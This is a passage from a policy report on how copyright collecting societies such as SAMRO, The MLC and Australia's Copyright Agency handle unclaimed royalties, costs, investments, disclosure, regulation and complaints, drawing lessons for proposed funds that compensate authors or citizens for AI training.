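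Unclaimed payments gave the agency a regular source of money. Australian rules required it to hold them for at least four years, after which they became general revenue for distribution. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Review of Code of Conduct for Australian Copyright Collecting Societies* (2019) reports that about A$4.21 million expired this way in 2015–16, or 3.2% of the money the agency had allocated four years earlier. If other years were similar, the fund held nearly four years' worth of expired money, so very little of it can have reached other members.

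The agency confirmed that the fund existed and said it was for supporting advocacy for members. It planned to cap the fund at A$15 million and resume distributing expired money to members. This suggests that the A$15.5 million was mostly a reserve, and that the agency had spent less than the full amount on lobbying.

Its defence has some merit. Fair use could have reduced what schools paid, so members had a financial interest in opposing it, and under the rules the expired money would have gone to them rather than back to the schools. But members can't judge whether a campaign is worth A$15.5 million if they don't know about it. Schools were also unknowingly funding a campaign against a change that might have lowered their bills.

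The worst feature was that the agency's campaign budget grew when it failed to find an owner. The government review recorded a concern that such uses of the money could weaken the incentive to search, though this doesn't prove that the agency searched less carefully. The legal scholar Rebecca Giblin told the review that when she joined a collecting society, she discovered it owed her money and had never contacted her.

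An AI fund should not use unclaimed money for advocacy or to offset its running costs. If recipients want the fund to pay for advocacy, they could vote each year on a separate deduction with a low maximum, perhaps 0.5%. Anyone who objected could have their share refunded or, if it was only a few pence and would cost more than that to refund, direct it to hardship grants.

### Article 12 of the European directive

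Article 12 of Directive 2014/26 sets out what societies in the EU may deduct. Before a rightsholder signs up, the society must explain its management fees and any other deductions, including those from investment income. Deductions must be reasonable in relation to the services the society provides and based on objective criteria. Management fees may not exceed the justified and documented costs of managing the rights. If deductions pay for social, cultural or educational services, the society must offer those services on fair criteria, particularly for who can use them and to what extent.

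The rule on documented costs prevents a society from making a hidden profit, but it doesn't prevent waste, because a society can document the cost of an office it doesn't need. The article sets no maximum percentage and doesn't mention political campaigns. It also wouldn't clearly cover a fund like the Copyright Agency's, which came from expired money rather than a deduction from payments. In the EU, the members' general assembly would decide how to use such money, so a campaign fund could be lawful if the assembly approved it.

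### Who should pay for administration

Paying for administration out of the royalty pool gives members a reason to object to waste, though few have enough at stake to check for it. It also gives successful songwriters a reason to oppose spending on searches for royalties owed to others. Managers can also pass unexpected costs on to members. When the broadcaster ITV took PRS to a copyright tribunal in 2015, PRS raised its fee on all television royalties by one percentage point for a year, including royalties from channels uninvolved in the case.

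Streaming services pay The MLC's running costs on top of royalties, and federal copyright judges set the amount for costs if the services and The MLC can't agree. Large companies with accountants are much better than scattered songwriters at questioning a budget. But they may object to spending on finding songwriters, because a streaming service pays the same royalties whether or not The MLC finds the songwriter. Publishers and songwriters have the opposite bias because they benefit from extra spending without paying for it.

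Charging administrative costs to the payer may also help recipients less than it appears to. An AI developer willing to spend £100 million in total could pay it all into a pool that loses £10 million to costs, or negotiate a £90 million pool and pay the £10 million separately. Recipients get £90 million either way. They gain only if the royalty is set first and not reduced to allow for the costs.

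An AI fund with a legally fixed payment should probably charge developers for administration, with an independent body approving the budget after hearing from both sides. That body should protect the money for matching and searches, which developers would be most tempted to cut. A fund that depends on voluntary payments would gain little from this and could deduct its costs openly instead.

### Paying $4 to 250 million people

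Small payments raise costs even when managers behave well. In one distribution to over 16,000 artists, MCSK's lowest payment was 637 shillings, a little over $4, according to Music In Africa's *Kenya*. An equal-dividend fund could easily face the same problem on a national scale.

Suppose a fund has $1 billion for 250 million people, or $4 each. If checking each person's details, sending the money and answering queries costs $1.50 per payment, administration takes $375 million, or 37.5% of the fund, and each person receives $2.50. The table compares this with some alternatives, using invented costs and ignoring interest.

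| Method | Average cost per year | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $4 every year | $375 million | 37.5% |
| Pay $12 every third year | $125 million | 12.5% |
| Pay $20 every fifth year | $75 million | 7.5% |
| Add $4 a year to existing tax refunds or benefits, at 10 cents each | $25 million | 2.5% |
| Do this for 90% of people and pay the rest separately at $1.50 each | $60 million | 6% |

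Paying less often saves a lot, and few people would miss $4 in the meantime. But some will move or die before the fifth year, so the fund would have to spend part of the savings finding them or their heirs.

*A minimum payment* has the same effect when everyone is owed the same amount. With a $10 threshold, everyone would wait until the third year and receive $12. In a contribution-based fund, the threshold would delay payment only to small recipients. Suppose 10 million people earn $52 a year each and 240 million earn $2. Paying the first group would cost only $15 million a year, or 1.5% of the pool, but the fund would hold back the second group's $480 million a year until their balances reached $10 in the fifth year. That is acceptable if the fund keeps the balances in their names. If it cancelled them after three years, the small earners would never be paid.

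ALCS has a similar problem with small sums owed to writers it hasn't located, because finding a writer often costs more than the writer is owed. It leaves these writers to search for their works online and claim the money.

*Existing tax or benefit systems* are the cheapest way to pay an equal dividend if the government has already checked people's identities and bank details, but they miss some people. If reaching the last 25 million cost $5 each instead of $1.50, total costs would rise from $60 million to $147.5 million, and the fund would spend $5 to deliver $4 to each of them. Managers whose pay depended on a low cost ratio would leave these people out. A fund could instead let their dividends build up for a few years and pay out the total when they next dealt with a public office.

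The fund could also pay fewer people. If it gave $40 each to 25 million people, at $1.50 per payment, its administrative costs would be $37.5 million, or 3.75% of the money. But it would first have to choose those people, and if checking eligibility cost even $1 for each of the 250 million, those costs would rise to almost 29%.

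## Protecting money while it waits to be paid

Paying people less often saves on transfers but leaves more money in the fund's account. A collecting society always holds some money, because new fees arrive before it has paid out the old ones. The size of this standing balance is roughly:

balance = annual collections × average delay in years

A society that collects £100 million a year and takes nine months to pay, on average, holds about £75 million at any time.

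| Average delay | Standing balance | Yearly interest at 1% | Yearly interest at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £25 million | £250,000 | £1 million |
| 9 months | £75 million | £750,000 | £3 million |
| 18 months | £150 million | £1.5 million | £6 million |

Suppose this society costs £10 million a year to run and keeps the interest. If the average delay grew from nine months to 18, interest at 4% would cover £6 million of its costs instead of £3 million, and the society could cut its commission from 7% to 4%. Members would probably welcome the cut, and hardly anyone would notice that a writer owed £100 had lost another £3 in interest.

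A large balance also tempts managers to take risks, because they get the credit for a good return while the members bear any loss. A 20% loss on £150 million would cost £30 million, nearly a third of a year's collections. Part of the balance has no known owner, so anyone who makes a false claim on it takes money from somebody who may not know the money exists.

### How much European societies were holding

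The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) for the law that became Directive 2014/26 found that societies that published the figures, such as GEMA and Belgium's SABAM, paid out only 27% to 45% of their collections in the year they received them. Between 5% and 10% was still unpaid three years later. In 2010 the major authors' societies owed rightsholders €3.6 billion and had €3.7 billion in available funds. All the EU's societies had collected about €6.1 billion the year before, so the debt equalled at least seven months' income. Each percentage point of interest on that debt was worth €36 million a year.

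A society that paid everybody six months after collecting would pay out only half its income in the same year, because money that arrived after June would go out the following year. By the same reasoning, paying out 27% to 45% within the year corresponds to a delay of seven to nine months. That delay is less worrying than the years it took to pay another 5% to 10%.

The European Commission also found that societies used the interest in different ways and often didn't make clear how. Some distributed it, while others spent it on running costs, as ALCS does now. The Commission thought spending it on running costs could weaken their incentive to pay promptly. Few countries had rules on the matter. Belgium required separate accounts and regulated investments, and the Netherlands was considering a ban on risky ones.

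Band and Butler report that Buma/Stemra, the Dutch music society, lost money on the stock market and in 2009 withheld 10.4% of each artist's payment as a result. Later accounts show how much returns can vary. According to Buma's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), financial income of €13.3 million equalled a third of its management costs in 2025. But in 2022 it lost €27.1 million, more than it spent on management that year. Its investments still made about €29.5 million from 2020 to 2025, so investing wasn't necessarily a mistake. However, songwriters whose money is held in a bad year may bear a loss while others get the gains.

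### Losses in Italy and Brazil

The Italian society SIAE lost €35.2 million in 2008 on a debt instrument issued by Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed that September. The Commission took the figure from SIAE's own annual report, so there is little reason to doubt it. Lending too much money to one borrower can cause a loss like this even if nobody acts dishonestly.

Band and Butler's own Italian case is an alleged fraud at a different society, IMAIE, which represented performers. They report that the government investigated whether IMAIE had channelled $24 million to $30 million into projects that did not exist. Their source is a magazine article about the investigation, not a court judgment.

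In 2004 ECAD, which collects music licence fees in Brazil, used about $500,000 in royalties to cover an operating deficit. It had kept the money because it had trouble identifying the owners, and was supposed to distribute it to other rightsholders after five years. Band and Butler cite the final report of a Senate inquiry, which also criticised large bonuses that ECAD's directors had paid themselves while it was losing money.

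In April 2012, after the inquiry, fifteen ECAD officials faced indictment over alleged embezzlement, fraud and price-fixing. The Senate's report is an official source for how ECAD used the retained royalties, but a parliamentary committee can't convict anyone, so the embezzlement and fraud claims against individuals were still only allegations.

### Claims on undocumented works at SAMRO

South Africa's SAMRO calls music "undocumented" when it lacks the information to identify the music's owners. According to SAMRO (2025), it keeps the royalties in interest-bearing accounts for three years while it looks for the owners, then adds any royalties still unclaimed to its general distribution. The interest goes there too. An owner who comes forward in time is paid at the rate that applied to the original distribution. If the accounts paid 7%, R1,000 held for three years would earn about R225, which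 would go to other members.

Until 2020, only large publishers could search the list of undocumented works. SAMRO then opened it to all its members through an online portal. This gave small composers the same chance to find their songs and let more people see which money had no known owner.

In 2022 SAMRO intercepted a multimillion-rand payment to a company called Sheer Publishing, and Fundudzi Forensic Services began investigating claims made through the portal. *Revealed — music publishing giants implicated in report on R62m irregular royalty claims* (Daily Maverick, 2025) describes the resulting report. Fundudzi concentrated on 60 publishers and composers with the largest or most numerous claims. It counted R61,985,176 in claims for the financial years 2020 to 2022, of which SAMRO had paid R31,384,854. It found no indication that the members who were paid had submitted proof of copyright.

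The R62 million in the headline includes claims that SAMRO never paid and others that may have been genuine, so it is not the amount stolen. SAMRO paid R31.4 million without apparent proof, which makes those claims unverified but not necessarily false. The Citizen's *Samro claims to be cracking down on corruption within its ranks* reports that SAMRO's internal processes had flagged only R3.4 million in claims as irregular. That is probably too low, since the same processes let the other payments through. The amount stolen is still unknown, partly because Fundudzi examined only a small part of the undocumented works.

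SAMRO accepts that fraud took place and says that certain composers, authors and publishers colluded with a former employee. Daily Maverick also reports that some of those involved were board members, and that insiders altered data to help people claim other members' works. Fundudzi recommended a criminal investigation of Sheer and further investigation of Sony Music Publishing, which declined to comment. Sheer's former head, who sat on SAMRO's board until 2022, said that a consultant had misused Sheer's database and also defrauded Sheer. The consultant, a former SAMRO manager, had told investigators that members could claim works without proof and that SAMRO could reverse a wrong claim "without any consequences".

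### What SAMRO did about it

SAMRO's chief operating officer, Mpho Mofikoe, opened a police case in June 2023. That December the board confirmed the fraud to members, admitted that its controls had been weak and said it was taking steps to recover the irregular payments, according to Music In Africa's *SAMRO board confirms fraud, hands matter to police*. SAMRO later said it was appointing more independent directors. It refused to publish the report, saying this could damage the police investigation.

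Many members learned more in July 2025, when Mofikoe spoke about the findings at a members' meeting. The members voted three publishers' representatives off the board, and within weeks SAMRO suspended Mofikoe. It said the suspension was a precaution over possible misconduct, not retaliation. Daily Maverick's *SA Music Rights Organisation board and executives flee offices* (2025) describes the follow-up meeting in August, which SAMRO held only online. More than 60 members went to its offices anyway, found them deserted and listened on the phone of the one person who had managed to log in. At least two of the three removed directors got their seats back.

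The police investigation was still open in September 2025, and there seem to have been no convictions since. SAMRO may have good reasons to keep evidence confidential during an investigation, but its members had to vote on directors implicated in the report without being able to read all of it.

*SAMRO's FY2026 results licensing revenue of R769.3 million* (Myers, 2026) reproduces SAMRO's results for the year to June 2026. The balance for undocumented works fell by 9.2% to R265.1 million, or from 43% of licensing revenue to 34%. SAMRO's target is 15%, and it has introduced software to match more works automatically. Slightly more than half of the fall in the percentage came from higher revenue, some of it one-off settlements for earlier years. If revenue had stayed flat, the balance would have been 39% of revenue. A balance can also fall because a society writes off old claims, so members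 need to know how much of the R27 million reduction was paid to the owners.

### The Dubai venture

SAMRO had also lost about R47 million on an attempt to set up a collecting society in Dubai. Daily Maverick's *An Embarrassment of Royalties (Part One)* describes the venture, drawing on two forensic reports and board minutes. South Africa's central bank refused to let SAMRO, a non-profit company, invest in a foreign entity, so SAMRO created another company in Dubai. Two consultants each received about R518,000 a month. By June 2017 the venture had used roughly R37 million of composers' and publishers' royalties and still had no federal licence to operate.

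In 2018 SAMRO blamed its former chief executive, Sipho Dlamini, who replied that he was a scapegoat and that most of it had happened after he left (Fin24, 2018). The dates partly support him. The venture began under his leadership, but he left in March 2016, and about R29 million of the R47 million was paid out in 2017 and 2018. SAMRO said its board had not been made fully aware of the risks. The second forensic report found grounds to try to recover some money from Dlamini, but also found that the board had failed in its oversight. Dlamini calls the findings against him false. SAMRO says the authorities reviewed the evidence and decided not to prosecute.

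The loss may have given SAMRO a reason to value unclaimed royalties. It wrote back R51.8 million of them in 2017 and R60.2 million in 2018, and Daily Maverick concludes that this money kept it afloat. SAMRO's policy is to distribute this money to members the following year, but it first passes through the income statement, where it could cover a loss before anyone calculates what is left to distribute.

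### Which safeguards would have helped

Another South African society, SARRAL, shows why a fund should keep recipients' money in *segregated accounts*, apart from its own. SARRAL collected composers' royalties from recordings and became insolvent. Band and Butler, citing a government-appointed commission, report that many composers lost large sums and that auditors couldn't verify what SARRAL had received and paid out over three years. A separate trust account would have kept SARRAL's creditors from taking whatever royalties remained. Such an account would also have made it harder for ECAD to cover its deficit with retained royalties. It would not have helped SIAE, because segregated money can still be invested badly.

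An *investment mandate* sets written limits on how a fund can invest its money. A fund that pays within 18 months has little reason to own shares. It could keep its money in bank deposits and short-term government bonds, with no more than 5% at any one bank or company. On a £75 million balance, the failure of one bank or company would then cost at most £3.75 million. These limits would have reduced SIAE's loss and could have ruled out the Dubai venture. Safe assets usually earn less over time, but recipients who want shares can buy them after they are paid.

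Article 11 of Directive 2014/26 requires collecting societies in the EU to account separately for rightsholders' money, including what it earns, and for their own assets. They may use that money only to pay rightsholders, apart from fees and other uses that the members' assembly has authorised. If they invest it, they must do so in the rightsholders' best interests and follow the assembly's policies on investment and risk. They must also diversify, and consider how safe the investments are and how quickly they could sell them.

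That list is sound but has gaps. Separate accounting doesn't require a separate bank account, let alone a trust. The article sets no numerical standard for diversification. It also allows an assembly to let the society pay its fees out of investment income, so a society that pays out slowly can still appear to charge low fees.

*Crediting interest to recipients* would close that last gap. Each person would receive the royalty plus interest for the time it had waited, as The MLC plans to do with its unclaimed royalties. A fund's managers would then gain nothing from delay. Their commission would look higher, because interest would no longer cover part of the fund's costs. Paying sooner, where possible, is better still, because halving the delay halves the amount anyone can lose or steal.

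None of these rules would have caught a false claim at SAMRO. Catching one requires *checks on claims*, starting with proof of ownership. Someone outside the fund should review every claim by its staff, its directors or their companies, and anyone who has left its staff in the past few years. The fund could also publish large claims for 60 days before paying them, so that the real owner can object. In the Anthropic settlement, letting claimants see one another's claims uncovered many mistakes. Too much paperwork would exclude composers who never had a contract, so a signed declaration might be enough for small sums. The fund would then need to add up each person's claims, so that no one could avoid the stricter checks by splitting a large claim into small ones.

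An *independent custodian*, usually a bank or trust company, holds the money and releases it only for purposes the rules allow. If SAMRO's rules had prohibited ventures like the one in Dubai, a custodian could have refused to send royalties there. A board can ignore its own mandate, but a custodian risks being sued if it releases money against the rules. A custodian would still pay a false claim that SAMRO had approved, because it doesn't know who wrote each song.

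### When the fund is meant to keep the money

Some proposed AI funds would hold shares in AI companies for decades and pay out only part of the value each year. These funds are meant to keep a large balance, so paying out faster would defeat their purpose. The main danger is that their entire value depends on one industry.

Suppose a fund holds $100 billion of AI shares and pays out 4% of their value each year. If the shares halve in price, the payout drops from $4 billion to $2 billion. A fund with a tenth of its money in AI shares would lose 5% of its value if its other shares held steady, though they would probably fall too in a crash of that size.

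There is a reasonable argument for accepting this risk. If AI takes many people's jobs, AI companies may become very profitable, and the fund would pay most when people most needed it. If AI disappoints, the shares would fall, but more people would still have their jobs. The argument depends on owning the right companies. The profits might go to a start-up the fund doesn't own, to chipmakers, or to ordinary businesses that use cheap AI. The fund should therefore hold a wide range of companies, including some outside AI, even if its first shares all come from a few developers. It could sell those first shares gradually on a published schedule, which would stop politicians from timing the sales and avoid pushing down the price with one large sale.

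Basing the payout on the fund's average value over the past five years would make it steadier. In the example, the payout after the crash would be $3.6 billion instead of $2 billion. But that is 7.2% of what the fund has left, so if prices never recovered, payments would have to keep falling for several years.

A fund like this would also benefit from anything that raised AI companies' profits, including weak safety rules. The government that owns it might hesitate to regulate companies whose share price determines every voter's dividend. Spreading the investments would reduce that conflict as well as the financial risk. Like a collecting society, the fund would need a custodian and a mandate, but its mandate should limit its holdings in any one industry as well as in any one company.

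## Disclosure, supervision and complaints

A custodian can refuse to send royalties to Dubai, but it can't judge whether a formula is fair or whether staff are looking hard enough for missing owners. Someone else has to check those things and be able to force a change. Governments have tried to do this with collecting societies by making them publish reports, relying on a code of conduct, giving a regulator power over them and exposing them to competition.

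### What European societies have to publish

The European Union's *Directive 2014/26/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) relies heavily on publication. A collecting society's annual transparency report is supposed to show outsiders whether it followed the directive's rules on payment, voting, deductions and investment. Under the annex, the report gives the society's income for each category of right and type of use, what it earned by investing that income, and whether rightsholders received those earnings. It also covers costs, deductions and money not yet paid. An auditor checks the accounts, and each rightsholder gets a separate yearly statement.

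Every country also names an authority to enforce the rules. Members, licensees and other societies can report a suspected breach to it, and it must have the power to impose sanctions.

Only five EU countries had written the directive into national law by the deadline of April 2016, according to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Directive 2014/26/EU on collective management of copyright* (2021). The Commission began proceedings against the other 23 and took the last four to the EU's Court of Justice in December 2017. All four passed their laws before the court ruled.

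The Commission's report also draws on two studies and discussions with societies, members and licensees to assess how the rules have worked. In one survey, 74% of rightsholders said their society acted in their best interests when it collected and distributed royalties. Only about half were positive about its transparency, its accountability and their own influence on its decisions. Some wanted a clearer explanation of how their society calculated their income. National authorities thought most societies published what they had to, but the annual reports differed so much in detail that they were hard to compare.

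The directive's nine-month limit for payments is one of the easiest rules to check, but fewer than half of the societies surveyed said they had paid out more than 90% of what they owed within that time. The directive allows delays for objective reasons, and societies blamed late or poor reports from licensees, among other things.

The Commission concluded that the directive had had a positive effect and needed no review. The Society of Audiovisual Authors welcomed this in *The Collective Rights Management Directive* (2022) as proof that societies were doing their job. The evidence is too weak to prove this. It consists largely of opinions collected after the reform, with little to compare them to, and the survey presumably reached few of the rightsholders whom societies had failed to find.

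Enforcement seems to have been light too. In many countries, the authorities rely on the societies' own assessments and periodic reports to check compliance with the rules on cross-border music licences. An authority that reads only what a society sends it doesn't add much to a published report. Only two of 22 authorities had ever told their counterpart in another country about a possible breach of the cross-border rules.

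### Why publication may change little

Members can learn nothing about their own payments from a report that is accurate and complete. The £100 that the hypothetical society owed a missing songwriter would not show up in its totals.

Societies also report different measures of success. A society that had paid out 88% of its money would look worse than The MLC with its 92% match rate, even though The MLC had paid out a smaller share. ALCS's accounts supported five different cost figures, depending on how cost was defined, and a society that can choose its own definition will probably choose the most flattering one. A fund's regulator should write the definitions, and the fund should use the same ones every year.

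The hardest problem is that few people have a reason to read the report. Suppose a wrong weight costs 10,000 members £20 each and an audit to find it would cost £30,000. The audit would recover £200,000, but no member would pay £30,000 to get back £20. This fits the Commission's evidence that societies have more legal disputes with licensees, who may owe them large sums, than with the rightsholders they pay.

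One solution is to let a small number of recipients, say 200, order an audit of a particular question at the fund's expense. They would need only to suspect a problem, since proving it is the auditor's job. The regulator could limit these audits to one or two a year to stop a determined group from using up the budget.

### A statement that one author could check

Disclosure works better when recipients can recalculate their own payment. The statement below is for an invented AI fund that pays per work, with a weight of 1 for a book and 0.25 for a very short work. The law gives authors two-thirds of the money.

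| Line | Whole fund | One author | What the author can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received from developers | £10,000,000 | – | Compare it with what developers say they paid |
| Interest earned | £200,000 | – | See that it went into the pool |
| Running costs, including partners' deductions | £1,000,000 | – | Compare them with the legal limit |
| Net pool | £9,200,000 | – | Work it out from the lines above |
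| Points | 920,000 | 10.5 (ten books, two short works) | Look for missing titles and wrong weights |
| Value at £10 a point | £9,200,000 | £105 | Multiply points by value |
| Author's two-thirds | – | £70 | Check the share against the law |
| Held: work not identified | £1,380,000 | – | Search the list of unmatched titles |
| Held: owner unknown or not found | £460,000 | – | Search for former names and co-authors |
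| Held: ownership disputed | £92,000 | £6.67 (one book) | See who else has claimed the book |
| Paid | £7,268,000 | £63.33 | Compare it with the bank statement |
| Payments found correct in a random recheck | 96% | – | Decide how far to trust the rest |

The author can check everything in the third column in a few minutes. The second column is harder to check, because if the fund had counted 100,000 points too many, each point would be worth too little but the author's arithmetic would still be correct. An auditor has to check the totals, and the fund should publish the auditor's findings with the statement.

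The fund should show the previous year's figures beside these and publish a separate table showing payments by size and payments to companies connected with its directors. An equal-dividend fund could leave out the points, but it should add the number of people eligible and the number paid.

### Australia's voluntary code

Australia's collecting societies have had a voluntary code of conduct since 2002. It sets standards of service and commits the societies to giving members and licensees a fair, cheap way to complain. An independent Code Reviewer checks every year whether the societies comply. The same person also reviewed the code itself every three years.

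In 2016 the Productivity Commission, an Australian government advisory body, recommended stronger governance and asked whether the code should be compulsory. The government's review, published in April 2019, concluded that it should stay voluntary. The Code Reviewer had found no major breach in more than 15 years, and the societies said the code had improved how they treated people.

That record is less reassuring than it looks. According to Band and Butler, the Copyright Agency built up its advocacy fund over four of those years without disclosing it in its annual reports. The reviewer may have missed this, but more likely the code didn't forbid it. If a code requires little, societies can comply with it and still do things their members would object to. The lack of breaches is then a rather circular reason for keeping the code voluntary.

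The review found that members and licensees often didn't understand the code's role, because so many other rules and bodies governed the societies. They wanted to know how societies calculated licence fees and divided the money. The review recommended plain English guides, a single website for all the societies' information, and standard reports on how fees were calculated and divided. It also recommended that a society that broke the code should have to notify its members and licensees and record the breach in its annual report. Finally, it recommended that someone other than the Code Reviewer carry out the three-yearly review, since the reviewer had in effect been assessing their own work.

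The societies had until 30 June 2019 to amend the code. The results were to be assessed in the next three-yearly review, due in 2020, before compulsion was considered again. The earlier review did not cover complaints about how the societies that run statutory licences manage their undistributed money, but it did recommend more openness about money that had expired.

A code of conduct costs little, and societies can change it faster than parliament can change a law. It suits matters such as how quickly staff answer letters, but it is a poor way to control unclaimed money because the people who write it may gain from a loose rule.

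### A regulator that can replace the operator

The US Copyright Office has a much stronger power over The MLC, because it can give The MLC's job to someone else. By law, it must review The MLC's role every five years. The Office's *Periodic Review of the Designations of the Mechanical Licensing Collective* (2024) explains that the operator must be a non-profit body created by copyright owners and must have the systems to do the work. It also needs the endorsement of owners who together have the largest share of the market, measured by royalties over the previous three years.

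Two non-profits applied in 2019 to be the operator. The Copyright Office thought The MLC had made the better case on technology, and only The MLC met the test for endorsement. Because endorsements are weighed by market share, that test comes close to letting the biggest publishers choose the operator. A rival with better matching software but no large publishers behind it would fail, and a songwriter whose songs go unmatched has almost no market share to count towards an endorsement.

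The first review began in January 2024, when the Office asked for targets for both the match rate and the share of money actually paid. It also noted that The MLC had called the tuning of confidence levels "critical" in its 2019 application, but reported in 2022 that it used no numerical measure of confidence in its matches. A society might never volunteer an explanation for such a discrepancy in its annual report.

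The U.S. Copyright Office's *First Periodic Review of the Designations of the Mechanical Licensing Collective* (2026) reports that the Office received more than 60 comments, most of them strongly in favour of The MLC. The Artist Rights Institute (2025) wanted a conditional renewal, with serious consideration of a new operator if The MLC missed its goals by the end of its second term. It suggested comparing The MLC's match rate with the 93% reported by CMRRA, a Canadian society. A firm target is a good idea, but it should cover the accuracy of payments as well as the match rate.

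The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, renewed The MLC's role in a decision published on 3 June 2026. The Copyright Office called the new licensing system "a great success", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation*. It also recommended that The MLC improve its database tools and disclose more about its match rates and investments. By then, according to its own figures (2026), The MLC had nearly 90,000 members and had distributed almost $4 billion.

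Renewal was probably the right decision, but the review put little pressure on The MLC. It took 28 months, and no rival could bid unless the Office first decided to remove The MLC. The next review starts in January 2029.

The U.S. Copyright Office has had a clearer effect through its power to make regulations. American songwriters can sometimes end an old contract and take back their rights, and The MLC needed a policy on who should then receive the royalties. An exception in the law can let existing recordings continue under the old contract, which raised the possibility of paying the former publisher. In 2022 the Office reached the preliminary view that The MLC's policy was "inconsistent with the law" and that the money belonged to the current owner of the rights. Its final rule took effect in August 2024 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Termination Rights, Royalty Distributions, Ownership Transfers,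 Disputes, and the Music Modernization Act*, 2024).

Few individual songwriters could have afforded to fight that case, and The MLC's board, with its publisher majority, had little reason to change the policy on its own. The Office could act without waiting for a review or threatening to replace anyone. An AI fund's regulator should have the same power to correct a single rule. If the regulator's only sanction is to close the fund, as in Kenya, it will hesitate to act, and recipients will suffer if it does.

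### Why competition disappointed in streaming

European policy also tried to make societies compete. EU court and competition decisions had already stopped them from turning away foreign members or requiring members to hand over all their rights. A songwriter could withdraw online rights from one society and take them to another, though not song by song. In theory, a badly run society would lose members to a better one, and streaming services could look for better terms.

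Hviid, Schroff and Street (2016) examined the result through interviews in *Regulating Collective Management Organisations by Competition*. They conclude that competition had not worked, at least for music streaming, and suggest this is partly because what the societies have to provide has changed. A radio station needs a licence for one country, but a streaming service wants to cover all of Europe, which in principle meant 28 national licences.

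More generally, competition between catalogues can fail because a streaming service can't replace one society's songs with another's, since its customers expect both. Supermarkets can compete because a shopper who dislikes one can buy the same milk at another.

Suppose 100 services want a licence, and every £1 on the total price makes one of them drop out. A single society would earn the most by charging £50, because it would sell 50 licences and collect £2,500. Now suppose two societies divide the songs between them, so that every service needs both licences. Each society does best by charging about £33, given what the other charges. The total price rises to about £67, only 33 services pay it, and together the societies collect about £2,222. Songwriters therefore receive less, and fewer people can listen.

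This model is simplified, and real societies don't set prices so freely, but some of the Commission's later findings are consistent with its conclusions. By 2021, streaming services still needed licences from many bodies, and their overall costs seemed to have risen. Societies hadn't reduced the fees they charged rightsholders for cross-border licensing, although many rightsholders thought the service had improved. Few rightsholders had used their right to move only their cross-border online rights, and most of those who had were publishers.

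The United States has had several performance rights societies for decades, and one of them, SESAC, has survived since 1931 with a small share of the market. Hviid and colleagues report that Katz used this as evidence against the idea of a natural monopoly. Several societies can clearly coexist, but it is less clear whether they discipline one another. A licensee that needs all of them must also find out which society represents which song. The U.S. Copyright Office noted in a November 2025 letter that four American societies had agreed to put their data on a shared platform.

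Two AI funds for authors would have the same difficulty if each licensed half of the books a developer wanted. Competition would work better for services a fund buys, such as matching software or payments, because the fund needs only one supplier and can replace it.

### How a complaint should proceed

Suppose the author in the example has written an eleventh book, which is missing from the statement. Including it would add £10 to the value of the author's works, and the author would get £6.67 of that. A complaint procedure has to be very cheap to be worth using for that amount.

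The first step is to correct the record, so the author needs the list of works credited to them and a way to add one, with its title and publication details. The MLC's public database helps because it contains the same data The MLC uses to pay people, according to The MLC (2024). Since October 2025, songwriters can also export a list of their registered works and ask for corrections, even if a publisher handles their royalties. But some commenters told the Copyright Office that The MLC's tool for settling excess claims covered only claims made in the past 90 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Copyright Office Keeps Music Royalty Collectives in Place* (2026). That is a short limit if authors get a statement once a year.

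The fund should pay for corrections, since most of them fix errors in its own data. It should give each correction request a reference number and a reply date, which would have saved authors in the Anthropic settlement from having to correct the same error twice. Corrections should also apply to past payments.

If the fund refuses, the author should be able to ask for an *internal review* by somebody who didn't make the original decision. The EU directive requires societies to answer members' complaints in writing and give reasons for rejecting them. The author needs to know which rule the fund applied and what evidence it relied on, including any rival claim to the book. The fund should also pay for the review. It should publish the number of reviews, their subjects and their results, because many complaints about the same rule probably mean that the rule is wrong.

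If the fund tells an author that it excludes books without an ISBN, another review by its own staff is unlikely to change that, so the author needs an independent decision-maker. The US Copyright Claims Board, which handles small copyright claims, has received over 2,000 of them since it opened in 2022, mostly from people without a lawyer. Most of these claims differ from a dispute with a fund, but they show that ordinary people will use a cheap tribunal. Perlmutter (2026), in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, describes the Board as working well, though her Office runs it and also found its proceedings too long and complex. The Office has recommended that one officer decide ordinary cases instead of the current three.

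The law lets people facing a claim at the Board opt out, and about 30% do. A fund should not have that choice, because it could then opt out of every case it expected to lose and leave the author to go to court.

The European directive requires independent procedures for disputes about cross-border music licences. Nineteen national authorities with such procedures answered a survey, and only three reported that anyone had used them. There may have been few disputes, or people may not have known that the procedures existed. A fund should therefore explain the next step in every letter that rejects a complaint.

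At this stage the author needs the fund's file on the book, and the decision-maker needs data on everyone else affected. A £500 hearing isn't worth holding over one author's £6.67 a year, but if the ISBN rule excludes one book by each of 3,000 authors, together they lose £20,000 a year. The decision-maker should be able to order the fund to correct the error for all of them, even if only one complained. The fund should cover the tribunal's costs through a budget set by the regulator, and authors should pay at most a small fee, refunded unless the complaint was plainly frivolous. Developers and large publishers can pay their own costs.

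A *court* should be the last step, for questions of law or very large sums. In court, the complainant may need figures for whole groups of recipients and a calculation of what each group would receive under a different rule. Rowntree's claim against PRS failed because it lacked an alternative rule. When the independent decision-maker certifies that a case raises a question affecting many people, the fund could pay both sides' legal costs up to a fixed limit. Recipients would then be paying for a lawsuit against their own fund, but they already pay its defence costs, and they would all get an answer.

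### When nobody can leave

Members of a voluntary society can leave if their complaints fail, but delays weaken this right. The Commission found that withdrawal could take from a few days to more than a year, and nearly half of the societies surveyed released rights only at the end of the financial year. About 3% of rightsholders said they had withdrawn all their rights and 6% some of them.

In a compulsory fund, leaving achieves even less. If the law lets developers train on every published book in return for a payment, an author who leaves the fund gives up the money while developers still use the book. Similarly, a citizen who refuses an equal dividend only loses the payment. In both cases the fund's income stays the same, so its managers have no financial reason to worry about losing unhappy recipients.

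A fixed term for the operator can replace some of that pressure. A term of, say, seven years would give the body that runs the fund time to build a database and be judged on the results, but it would do little if renewal were automatic.

*Competitive reappointment* would let rivals bid before the operator's term ends. The American system has the right legal foundation for this, because if the Copyright Office replaces The MLC, it must make rules for transferring licences, money, records and data to the successor. Without such rules, the old operator could make itself impossible to replace by keeping the database. An AI fund should go further and invite bids at the end of every term, even if the current operator has done well. It should judge bidders on measured results, such as the share of money paid to the right people, and should not require endorsement by the largest members.

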